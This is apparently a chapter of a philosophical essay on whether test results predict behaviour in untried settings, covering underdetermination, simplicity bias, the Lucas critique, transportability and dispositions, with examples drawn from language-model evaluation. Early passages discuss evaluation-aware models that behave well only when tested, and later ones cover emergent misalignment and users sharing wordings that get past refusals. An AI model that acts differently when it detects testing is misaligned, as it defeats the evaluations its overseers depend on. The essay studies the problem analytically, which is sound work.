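In all these examples the tester could in principle have tried the missing cases. Sometimes she can't, because the system's behaviour depends on whether someone seems to be testing it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test. The software ran the full pollution controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the standard test would not have revealed this, however many times it was done.

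Suppose that B in the box of switches is really a sensor that comes on only when no tester is present. A tester can then never observe the eight settings with B on, so 2⁸ = 256 functions will fit her observations even if she tests every other setting. One is "lit when A is on", and another is "lit when A is on and B is off".

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if language models can be *evaluation-aware*, good conduct in a finite programme of tests does not show that a model is *aligned*. An aligned model, in this sense, holds to the norms its developers intend in every situation. A model is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on some signal that is statistically related to the tests. The signal need not identify a test for certain, and might only be a typical style of question. Good conduct in the tests shows only that the model belongs to a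 class of models that give the same probability to every set of results the tests could produce, and some models in that class may behave differently elsewhere.

The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A model may depend on the signal by accident, because its training fitted it too closely to the peculiarities of tests, or it may use the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings. Santos-Grueiro points out that the two cases look the same within the tests, though they might need very different remedies.

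His result applies only to a given programme of tests, and a different programme may separate models that the old one could not. This happened with the diesel cars when researchers drove some of them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Bad conduct in a test also rules out every hypothesis on which the model never behaves that way. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry for abilities: success in a test shows that a system can do something, but failure shows that it lacks the ability only if the system was cooperating.

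Developers can look for signs that a model has noticed a test. The developers of the language model Beam measured how often it said it was being tested, both in safety tests and in ordinary use (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A much higher rate in the tests would have suggested that the tests were unrealistic and that the model might behave differently in ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. But the developers warn that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

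### Are simple functions more likely?

The main reply to the underdetermination argument is that some of the functions that fit are more likely than others. After seeing the lamp's first 12 results, few people would consider the 0110 function as likely as "lit when A is on".

Bayes' rule shows what this reply needs. If S is the set of observations, the probability of a function f after the observations is

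P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is its probability beforehand. If f fits every observation then P(S | f) is 1, and if it misses any then P(S | f) is 0. So the observations eliminate some functions and leave the rest in the same proportions as before. Suppose we began by thinking "lit when A is on" twice as likely as "lit when A is on and B is off", and everything else negligible. After the 12 tests, we should think there is a two-thirds chance that the lamp will light when A and B are both on. The tests did nothing to produce the ratio of two to one. We need some other reason for it.

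Researchers have found a bias towards simple functions in neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that when experimenters set a small network's weights at random, the functions it computed most often were all simple. Mingard and colleagues later measured and varied this bias. They judged a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. A function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, and in one version of the network these trends roughly cancelled, so simple functions as a group had a real chance of coming up even though complex ones were far more numerous.

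Mingard and colleagues then weakened the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained both versions of the network until they fitted 64 cases perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the version with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. Even in that version, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The bias has to be enormous because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

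These experiments show that we can't work out how likely training is to produce a particular function by counting the functions that fit. If all of them were equally likely, networks would do no better than chance on cases held back from training, but they often do far better. The bias helps only when the function to be learned is simple, and both versions did poorly on very complex ones. Averaged over all possible functions, they do no better than a learner that picks at random from those that fit, as the "no free lunch" theorems imply.

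So the reply also needs a premise about the world. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, defend one for networks that classify images. Training tends to favour smooth functions, which avoid large swings in value. They argue that this helps the networks succeed on new images only because neighbouring points in natural images usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. They add that networks of current designs may fail to learn from data without such structure.

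This gives good support to predictions about new cases from the same source as the old ones, if the source has the kind of structure the learner favours. The support is weaker when the new cases differ systematically from the old. Nobody had tried the lamp with A and B both on, and two simple functions fill that gap in opposite ways. Their full lists of outputs, 0000000011111111 and 0000000011110000, are both easy to compress. A preference for simplicity makes 0110 unlikely, but gives only a slight reason to choose between these two. It also helps little with a device like M3 or the diesel cars, whose designers deliberately added a complication.

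As Goodman pointed out, what counts as simple also depends on the vocabulary. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". A network's design and training determine which functions are easier for it to learn, and so which are simple for that network, but people may not know which functions those are. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines a case that experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict. When developers train a language model further on a narrow set of harmful examples, it may begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The experiments showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general behaviour is more stable and efficient for it.

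Researchers dispute how robust this effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to small features of the training examples. In these experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the harm almost at once, mostly because of differences in the length of the answers. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad conduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

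## When a regularity can be carried to a new setting

A preference for simple patterns helps with new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. When the new cases come from somewhere else, we need to know which differences between the two settings would break the pattern. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have studied this problem under names such as "external validity" and "extrapolation", largely because people want to apply the result of an experiment in one place to another.

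### Degrees of invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) defines a generalisation's *domain of invariance* as the set of changes under which it would still hold. Some of these changes affect only background conditions, while others affect the variables in the generalisation itself.

A generalisation can easily stay true when background conditions change. One of Woodward's examples is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". If this was true, it would have stayed true whatever the barometric pressure in Paris. But putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. Woodward therefore counts a generalisation as invariant only if it holds under at least some interventions on its own variables. Generalisations that meet this condition can be more or less invariant.

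Woodward takes an example of low invariance from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. Speed tests on a flat, dry road might give an accurate relation between the pressure on a car's accelerator pedal and its top speed. A driver could use this relation to hold a chosen speed. But a hill, a headwind, a different fuel or clean spark plugs would change it, and pressing hard enough would break the pedal. The laws of thermodynamics, which also apply to the engine, would still hold under all these changes. Woodward thinks the pedal relation does explain the car's speed within its domain, though the explanation is shallow.

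One generalisation is clearly more invariant than another if it survives every change that the other does and some more besides. The ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation are related in this way. For one mole of gas, the equation is

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where a depends on the attraction between molecules and b on their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two give pressures within half a percent of each other. If we squeeze the gas into 1 litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11% higher than van der Waals's equation does, and the equation is much closer to the truth.

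Often neither domain contains the other, and then we have to decide which changes matter. Woodward points out that the changes that matter vary between sciences. Physicists want fundamental laws to hold at every place and time. Economists want their principles to hold when prices and people's information change, but don't need them to hold after brain surgery.

Invariance also differs from *scope*, the number of systems or kinds of system that a generalisation covers. A formula for one kind of spring has narrow scope, but it may hold for that kind of spring under many changes. Someone who wants to predict a single system needs invariance but not wide scope.

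### When people respond to the policy

Economic regularities often stop holding when a government tries to use them. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high. This pattern, the Phillips curve, seemed to imply that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the pattern gave no reason to expect this, and his argument became known as the Lucas critique.

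In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when they think that the price of their own goods has risen compared with other prices. Each seller sees her own price immediately but can only estimate the general price level. If all prices rise unexpectedly, she partly mistakes this for a rise in the relative price of her goods, so she produces more. In a simple version of the model,

output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

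where k is positive. Unemployment tends to fall as output rises, so this gives a Phillips curve.

Suppose that k is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so people expect 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 5%, output is 1.5% above normal. In a year when inflation is 1%, output is 0.5% below normal. An economist who plots these years will find a steady upward line. But if the government kept inflation at 5%, output would return to normal rather than stay 1.5% above it, because people would come to expect 5% and the term in brackets would fall to zero. If the policy also made inflation more erratic, k would shrink, because sellers would attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

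Lucas gave a second example, in which he could estimate the size of the error. An investment tax credit lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax. Economists had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms expected every change to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end next year have a reason to buy now. Lucas compared a credit that firms expect to last with one that comes often and never lasts. The temporary credit raises the amount of equipment that firms want by more, and the ratio of the two effects is

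(2 + r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the annual cost of capital and d is the rate at which equipment wears out. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, the ratio is about 7. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though Lucas expected a model with more realistic delays to give a somewhat smaller figure.

Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct recent errors, so they could track slow changes in the economy without knowing the cause. He argued that this success didn't show what would happen under a new policy, because firms and workers change their behaviour in response to policies.

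The critique depends on how quickly people's expectations catch up with events. If people are slow to notice a change, the old pattern may last for a while. Keynesian economists also doubted that the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. But even if people respond slowly, a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee a good prediction about a new policy.

Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy that followed a fixed and widely understood rule, since they could work out how people would respond to it. This approach relies on a regularity in how people make decisions instead of the Phillips curve, and that regularity may still hold when the policy changes. Woodward notes that this is why many microeconomists look for invariant relations in the behaviour of individuals.

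### Reweighting for a new mix

An overall rate can change in a new setting because the mix of cases is different, even if the behaviour in each kind of case stays the same. Suppose developers test a language model on harmful requests, and it refuses 90% of those in English and 50% of those in a rarer language. Since 90% of the test requests are in English, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. The developers then release the model in a country where only 40% of harmful requests are in English and the rest are in the rarer language. If the refusal rate within each language stays the same, the model will refuse 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of harmful requests there.

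Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when calculations like this are correct. They complained that earlier writers had mostly listed "threats" to generalising from experiments and had rarely stated assumptions that would permit it. They suggested this was because citing threats makes a writer seem prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect in each age group is the same in both cities, then

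P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z)

where P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P′ for probabilities in New York, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the sum runs over all the age groups. The expression do(x) means that experimenters set the treatment to x, as opposed to observing who happens to choose it. So we take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. In the refusal example, z is the language, y is a refusal, and x is the sending of a harmful request.

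To show what the formula assumes, Pearl and Bareinboim use *selection diagrams*. They start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. They then add a node S, with an arrow to each variable whose value may arise differently in the two settings. For the refusal example, the diagram might be

S → language → refusal

The most important assumption here is that no arrow runs directly from S to refusal. This means that the model is equally likely to refuse a request in a given language whichever setting the request comes from. If that is true, the reweighting is correct.

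The calculation fails if the rates within each language change too. Suppose users in the new country share wordings that get the model to answer harmful requests. The model now refuses only 80% of harmful requests in English and 30% in the rarer language. The overall rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%, well below the predicted 66%. The diagram should have included an arrow from S to refusal. With that arrow, the test results and the new mix of languages are not enough to work out the new rate.

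Reweighting can also make a prediction worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded people's language skills and not their ages. Skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it varies with age, which does. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn language skills earlier, the treatment will have the same average effect in both cities, and reweighting by skill will introduce an error. If New Yorkers' skills differ because their ages do, the average effect may well differ too. The researchers can't tell which case holds by using their data on skill, treatment and outcome.

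The same thing could happen with the refusals. Suppose the model's behaviour doesn't depend on language, and it refuses 95% of plain requests and 45% of requests disguised as fiction. In the tests, 10% of the English requests and 90% of those in the rarer language were disguised. This gives the rates the developers measured, 90% in English and 50% in the rarer language. Over the whole test, 18% of requests were disguised. If the share is also 18% in the new country, in both languages, the model will refuse 86% of requests there, as it did in the tests. The developers' adjustment for language would then make their prediction wrong by 20 percentage points.

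| Setting | English | Rarer language | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% of requests, 90% refused | 10% of requests, 50% refused | 86% |
| New country, same rates within each language | 40% of requests, 90% refused | 60% of requests, 50% refused | 66% |
| New country, users share wordings | 40% of requests, 80% refused | 60% of requests, 30% refused | 50% |
| New country, only disguise matters | 40% of requests, 86% refused | 60% of requests, 86% refused | 86% |

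The new setting may also contain kinds of cases that were not tested. If 35% of requests are in English, 55% are in the rarer language and 10% are in an untested third language, the first two contribute 59 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the third could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points.

Larger diagrams may need more complicated formulas. For example, if the treatment itself changes z, as a heart drug might change cholesterol level, the weights have to come from how z responds to the treatment in the new setting. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula for a selection diagram whenever one exists. But the researchers have to supply the diagram. If they can't rule out a difference between the settings for any of the variables, S points to every variable and the experiment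 contributes nothing to the prediction.

### The extrapolator's circle

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is often hard to justify. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. They may contain different amounts of a relevant factor, the factor may have a different influence in each, or the causal structure may differ, as when a link in one population is missing from the other. Reweighting corrects only for differences in amount.

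Khosrowi gives the example of extra teaching outside class, which may help pupils in one population to get more out of school. In another, it may lower pupils' confidence and marks because classmates look down on those who need it. In his notation, the effect of schooling is β + γW, where W is the amount of extra teaching. Suppose β is 2 in both populations, and γ is 3 in the first and −3 in the second. If W averages 0.5 in the first population, the average effect of schooling is 3.5. If W averages 0.2 in the second, reweighting predicts an average effect of 2.6, but the true average is 1.4.

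To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to find out what γ is in the second population. But if they can measure how schooling affects pupils there, they don't need the results from the first. Similarly, developers who measure refusal rates in the new country to check that they match the tests no longer need the tests. This is the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that a result carries over to a target, we seem to need to know so much about the target that we wouldn't need the result.

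*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) argues that researchers can use reweighting formulas to see which conclusions would follow from which assumptions, but that they still need evidence that the assumptions are true, and this evidence must not make the original experiment redundant.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way out of the circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). According to Russo's review of the book, *Comparative process tracing* (2009), Steel wanted an account of extrapolation that would work with only partial information about the target, and even when the two populations differed in relevant ways.

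In his method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers first work out the mechanism in a population or species they can experiment on. They then compare it with the mechanism in the target, but only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Differences at early stages matter only if they affect later ones, so checking a late stage may be enough.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that comes from mould on food. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several species of animal, though its strength varied with how each species metabolised it. People who had been exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Khosrowi represents the mechanism in animals as a chain:

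C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to the poison, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are stages of metabolism. Suppose that humans are most likely to differ from the animals at Z and E, and that all of the poison's influence on cancer passes through E. Researchers then need only check whether exposure changes E in humans. If it does, any differences at X, A, Z or B have not blocked the poison's influence. The animal experiments still contribute by showing that E leads to cancer.

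Steel concludes only that aflatoxin is a cause of cancer in humans if no pathway in the mechanism works against the others and some humans have the mechanism intact. We can't infer from this how many cancers it causes. Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss, another philosopher of science, has questioned whether the researchers escaped the circle in this case.

### Predicting what has not happened yet

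Khosrowi's own objection is that the method rarely helps with prediction. People had already eaten food with aflatoxin in it, and some already had cancer. The researchers were trying to find what had caused those cancers. Khosrowi calls this *attributive extrapolation*. A government considering a new policy needs *predictive extrapolation*, because neither the policy nor its effects have occurred in the target population.

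He illustrates the problem with free insecticide-treated bed nets. Suppose the nets reduced malaria in one population because people hung them properly over their beds. In some places, people use such nets for fishing instead. To compare the mechanisms with statistics from a second population, researchers would check whether people who received nets hung them up, and whether people who hung them up had less malaria. But if nobody there has ever had a net, these statistics don't exist. The researchers could hand out some nets to collect them, but then they would be measuring the effect they had wanted to predict.

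This objection applies to statistics about the target population, the kind of evidence economists tend to prefer. Khosrowi suggests that other kinds may help. Researchers could catch mosquitoes where the second population lives and test the insecticide on them. They could also ask people there what they would do with a net. He admits that people may misjudge what they would do or have a reason to mislead the researchers. Researchers couldn't learn how large the effect would be even from truthful answers, but they might gain more confidence in an assumption that reweighting needs.

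Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a case where such questions might have helped. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu cut severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The Bangladesh programme targeted mothers, but in rural areas men did the shopping, and in some households a mother-in-law was in charge of the food. Families also often gave the extra food to other members. Before running the programme, researchers could have learned who did the shopping.

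Howick and colleagues also warn that people's beliefs about mechanisms are often wrong or incomplete. Doctors had good reason to think that certain drugs would prevent sudden death after a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed extra, irregular heartbeats. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients who took two of these drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they had other effects that the doctors' account of the mechanism left out.

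The philosopher Francesco Guala offers an alternative based on analogy, which van Eersel, Koppenol-Gonzalez and Reiss (2019) summarise in *Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes*. Researchers make the experiment as similar to the target as they can in every respect they have reason to think matters. They then check whether data from the target show the same pattern as the experiment. If they do, the researchers infer that the pattern has the same cause in both.

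Guala's example concerns auctions of leases for offshore oil, in which companies seemed to pay too much. A tract of seabed is worth about the same to every company, but nobody knows how much that is, so the company that most overestimates its value is likely to win, a problem called the "winner's curse". In a laboratory auction, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that people bid less when they received public information about an item's value, which suggested that they had been overestimating it. If the same thing was happening in the real auctions, companies should have made more profit when more was publicly known about a tract, and an earlier study of the leases had found that they did.

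According to Russo, Steel objected that Guala doesn't specify where researchers should compare the two systems, and so doesn't escape the circle. Guala's method also seems no better than Steel's at meeting Khosrowi's objection. Researchers could compare the companies' profits with the laboratory results only because the companies had already bought leases at auction. Both methods are therefore better for explaining what has already happened in a target than for predicting what a new intervention will do there.

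### When the regularity is enough

When new cases come from the same source as the old ones, as with a local coin fresh from the bank, a regularity is enough for prediction even if we know nothing about the properties or parts that produce it. If only the mix of cases has changed, we can reweight the old results to match, as long as we know the new mix and have tested every kind of case in it, and the results for each kind stay the same.

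Unlike people who study patients or voters, the developers of a language model can keep the system they study fixed. If they don't change the model's weights, its instructions or the software around it, it will respond to any given request with the same probabilities in every country. The refusal rate within a language can then change only if the requests in that language change. The developers could therefore sort requests by subject, length and disguise as well as by language, until the requests in each group were so similar that the group's refusal rate hardly varied between settings.

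However, finer groups are harder to fill. Ten languages, twenty subjects and five styles of disguise make 1,000 groups. A test of 5,000 requests would average only five per group, and many groups might have none. In the extreme case, each request is its own group, and the developers must again predict untested cases from tested ones.

So it helps to find a few groups that respond differently. Van Eersel and colleagues suggest using a statistical method to look for these groups in the results themselves. In one study they describe, researchers gave memory tasks to 210 children aged 5 to 12. No age group seemed to rely specifically on verbal or visual memory. The method instead sorted the children into five groups that did differ in this way, and age had little to do with which group a child was in. Researchers can then describe each group by its members' other features and look for similar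 people in the target setting. They still have to assume that those people will respond in the same way.

If a regularity has held in varied settings, that is also some evidence that it will hold in a new one. For example, if the refusal rate within each language has been the same in five countries, there is some reason to expect the same rate in a sixth. The evidence is stronger if the five countries differed in ways that seemed likely to affect the rate, such as how people disguise their requests. But this record is itself a regularity, and the sixth country may differ in a way that none of the others did.

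It also matters how precise the prediction needs to be. Khosrowi points out that predicting the size of an effect takes stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one. If the developers had predicted only that the model would refuse less often in the new country than in the tests, they would have been right whether the true rate was 66% or 50%, but wrong if only disguise mattered.

When people may respond to a policy based on the regularity, we need reason to think their response won't change the regularity. Without that, we can keep correcting the regularity as new results arrive, as Lucas's forecasters did. This works if the changes are gradual and the early mistakes do little harm.

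The developers have no refusal rate to reweight or correct for a language that nobody has tested. To predict one, they need a view about what the model's refusals depend on.

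## What a disposition adds to a regularity

The developers might predict refusals in the untested language by saying that the model is disposed to refuse requests for help causing harm. This goes further than listing the requests it has refused, because a thing can have a disposition without showing it. A glass may be fragile for a century without breaking. So if we know that something has a disposition, we seem to know something about occasions that have not happened yet. Philosophers disagree about what this knowledge consists of.

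### If someone struck it, it would break

In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to explain words like "soluble" with a rule about tests: if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, this rule doesn't determine whether something that is never put into water is soluble. It classifies only the lumps of sugar that people have already tested, so it is no more useful for prediction than a list of results.

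Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine turned instead to what would happen. On the *simple conditional analysis*,

x is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if x would do M if C held.

Most philosophers now think that counterexamples have refuted the view that a glass in a cupboard is disposed to break when struck because it would break if someone struck it. The view covers untried cases, and it makes a disposition look like a regularity extended from actual cases to possible ones.

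C. B. Martin's counterexample concerns a wire, which is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He imagined a dead wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and then makes it live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, yet until then it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever a conductor comes near. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if the conditions for showing it would also add or remove it. George Molnar pointed out that fuses are real devices of the reverse kind.

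Mark Johnston described a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing is a *mask*: it leaves the glass just as fragile but blocks the process that would lead from a knock to a break. Alexander Bird's *antidotes* block such a process after it has started. In the version in *Teleological Dispositions*, a poison is already killing someone when she takes the antidote, which stops it from doing any more damage. She survives, even though the poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it.

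An object can also seem to have a disposition that it lacks. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear it. If the dish were struck, that person would come and tear it apart, so it would break even though it isn't fragile.

| Object | Has the disposition? | Would respond where it is now? | Would respond without the interference? |
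|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with Martin's device | No | Yes | No |
| Live wire with the device in reverse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fragile glass in packing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poison, with the antidote to hand | Yes | No | Yes |
| Styrofoam dish near the man who hates it | No | Yes | No |

In every row, the disposition matches what the object would do without the interference, not what it would do now. This matters for prediction because a new setting may lack the interference. If a courier has dropped the packed glass fifty times and it has always survived, he will be wrong to expect it to survive the first drop after someone unpacks it.

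A disposition may also appear only under very specific conditions. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman discuss objects with an "Achilles' heel", such as a sturdy concrete block that would shatter if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the right angle. We would not normally call the block fragile. On their view, an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in enough of the ways someone might drop it, so dispositions come in degrees. Suppose the block would break in one of every 10,000 ways of dropping it. If people drop it 200 times at random, it has about a 98% chance of surviving every time. Surviving all 200 would be good evidence about the next random drop, but not about what will happen when someone who knows about the corner aims for it.

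### Repairing the analysis

If we repair the claim that the glass would break if someone struck it by adding "other things being equal", we need to say which other things, or the claim may be trivially true.

Lewis's more precise repair requires the object to have some *intrinsic* property, one that does not depend on its surroundings. If the object kept that property while C held, the property and C would together cause it to do M. This gives the right answer about the live wire with the reverse device, because the wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them. The repair doesn't help with masks, because the packed glass keeps its atomic structure throughout and still survives.

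Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it has a different disposition, to break when struck without packing. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* replies that to define fragility this way, Choi has to exclude everything that could interfere. He could hardly finish the list without adding "and anything else that stops a fragile thing from breaking", which would make the definition circular. This seems a serious problem for a definition but a smaller one for prediction, because both sides agree about what the glass will do inside and outside the box, and predicting a particular case only requires finding out which interferences are present.

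Michael Fara's analysis comes closest to stating what a disposition adds to a regularity. He starts from sentences such as "John walks to school", which can be true even if John gets a lift when it snows. Such a sentence can also be true by accident, for example if it always seems to rain when someone leaves the house. On Fara's account, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it does M in C. So a disposition is a regularity that can have exceptions, together with an intrinsic property of the object that helps to explain the regularity.

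If that is right, we can expect a disposition to survive a change of surroundings, though the new surroundings may mask it. For example, the coin acceptor is still sensitive to diameter on the ferry in heavy seas, but the rolling may stop that sensitivity from showing.

But some dispositions seem to depend on surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker noted that his key would lose its power to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would be the same. Jennifer McKitrick argues that there are many such *extrinsic* dispositions, including visibility and vulnerability. The acceptor's disposition to take local coins appears to be one of them, because a decision by the central bank can remove it. So besides calling something a disposition, we have to ask which changes would remove it.

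### Does a disposition need a basis?

A glass is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, which is the *causal basis* of its fragility. Some philosophers think that every disposition must have a causal basis. Others think there could be *bare* dispositions, with no further property of the object to explain why they manifest.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* sets out David Armstrong's argument that we could not justify some ordinary beliefs unless dispositions have a basis. Suppose a rubber band has stretched every time anyone pulled it, and it is now lying in a drawer. We believe it is still elastic. Armstrong thought we were entitled to believe this only if the band's elasticity was necessarily connected to its structure, which has not changed. Otherwise, for all we know, the band might lose its elasticity whenever we stop pulling.

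D. H. Mellor replied that this is just the problem of induction. We also believe, without proof, that the band's structure stays the same while nobody examines it. If we may assume that structures persist unobserved, we may assume that dispositions do too.

Mellor seems right that a good record can support belief in a disposition even if we know nothing about its basis. But he and Armstrong were discussing a rubber band pulled under ordinary conditions, and knowing the basis matters more in conditions nobody has tried. A band cooled in liquid nitrogen shatters when hit, which a record of pulls at room temperature would not have suggested. Someone who knew that rubber stretches because its long, tangled molecules can move and uncoil would have had reason to doubt that the band would still stretch when cold.

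The two views of dispositions have different consequences for prediction. If having a disposition only means that certain conditionals are true, each untested condition brings another conditional, which we can support only by its likeness to those we have tested. If the conditionals share a basis, evidence about that basis bears on all of them, including the untested ones.

But we can use such evidence only if we know what the basis is. A vase and a house of cards are both fragile, the vase because of its atomic structure and the house of cards because of the way its parts lean on each other. A firm knock will destroy either, but a draught will destroy only the house of cards. So if we know only that an object is fragile, we can't predict what a draught will do to it.

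### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Many of the words we use about people's minds seem to cover a large group of dispositions. "Believes" is one of them, according to *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000). On this account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Some are dispositions to act, such as to go to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there, or to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house.

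These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel counts the stinginess as an excuse, so it doesn't count against Joe's having the belief. It masks his disposition to offer the beer, just as the packing masks the glass's disposition to break.

Schwitzgebel also explains that such a concept would be useful for prediction because people who have some of the dispositions in a cluster tend to have many of the others. If Joe has told us there is beer in the fridge, we can predict that he will be surprised to find it empty, even if we have never seen him surprised. We could not have made this prediction by extending the regularity "Joe says yes when someone asks him about beer".

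The prediction does depend on another regularity, which is that these dispositions usually occur together in people. That regularity may not hold for other systems. For example, Block's machine, which replies from stored conversations, could tell us that there was beer in the fridge but would never go and get one.

It sometimes fails for people too. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen learned Spanish at school and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Saying that she believes the rule is reasonable if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but misleading if we want to know what mistakes she will make in Madrid. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.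 We should then base each prediction on the disposition that bears on it.

### Are beliefs stored in the mind?

The main rival to this account is *representationalism*. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes it as the view that a person who believes something has a representation with that content stored in her mind, ready for use in reasoning. For example, when she wants a beer, she retrieves "there's beer in the fridge" and heads for the kitchen.

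Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that this view "overcommits on cognitive architecture", meaning it assumes too much about how the mind is organised. He illustrates why he thinks the assumption is unnecessary with an example in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), in which aliens arrive on Earth and we know nothing about what is inside them. One says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, and feels surprised if there is none. Schwitzgebel thinks this is enough for us to count the alien as a believer, whatever is inside it.

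Schwitzgebel also argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) that the assumption is implausible for people. In his example, Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 100 bottles, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and place, with ten possibilities for each, there are 10⁹ of them. Storing only 1% of these would still take 10 million representations.

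Representationalists can answer that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and quickly derives the rest when she needs them. But then anything she can quickly derive has to count as something she believes, and Schwitzgebel thinks this counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people didn't believe it until they did the sum.

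The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism, accept that knowing someone's traits can help us predict what he will do. A conscientious person, for example, probably won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they object that a list of dispositions doesn't explain how people acquire, keep and change their beliefs, and they think stored representations do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that people acquire some beliefs automatically, even from claims that they consciously reject. They also discuss how people keep beliefs, citing the "sleeper effect". Someone who dismisses a claim because it came from an unreliable newspaper may later find it more convincing as they stop associating it with the newspaper. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to see why a disposition would grow stronger when nothing has triggered it.

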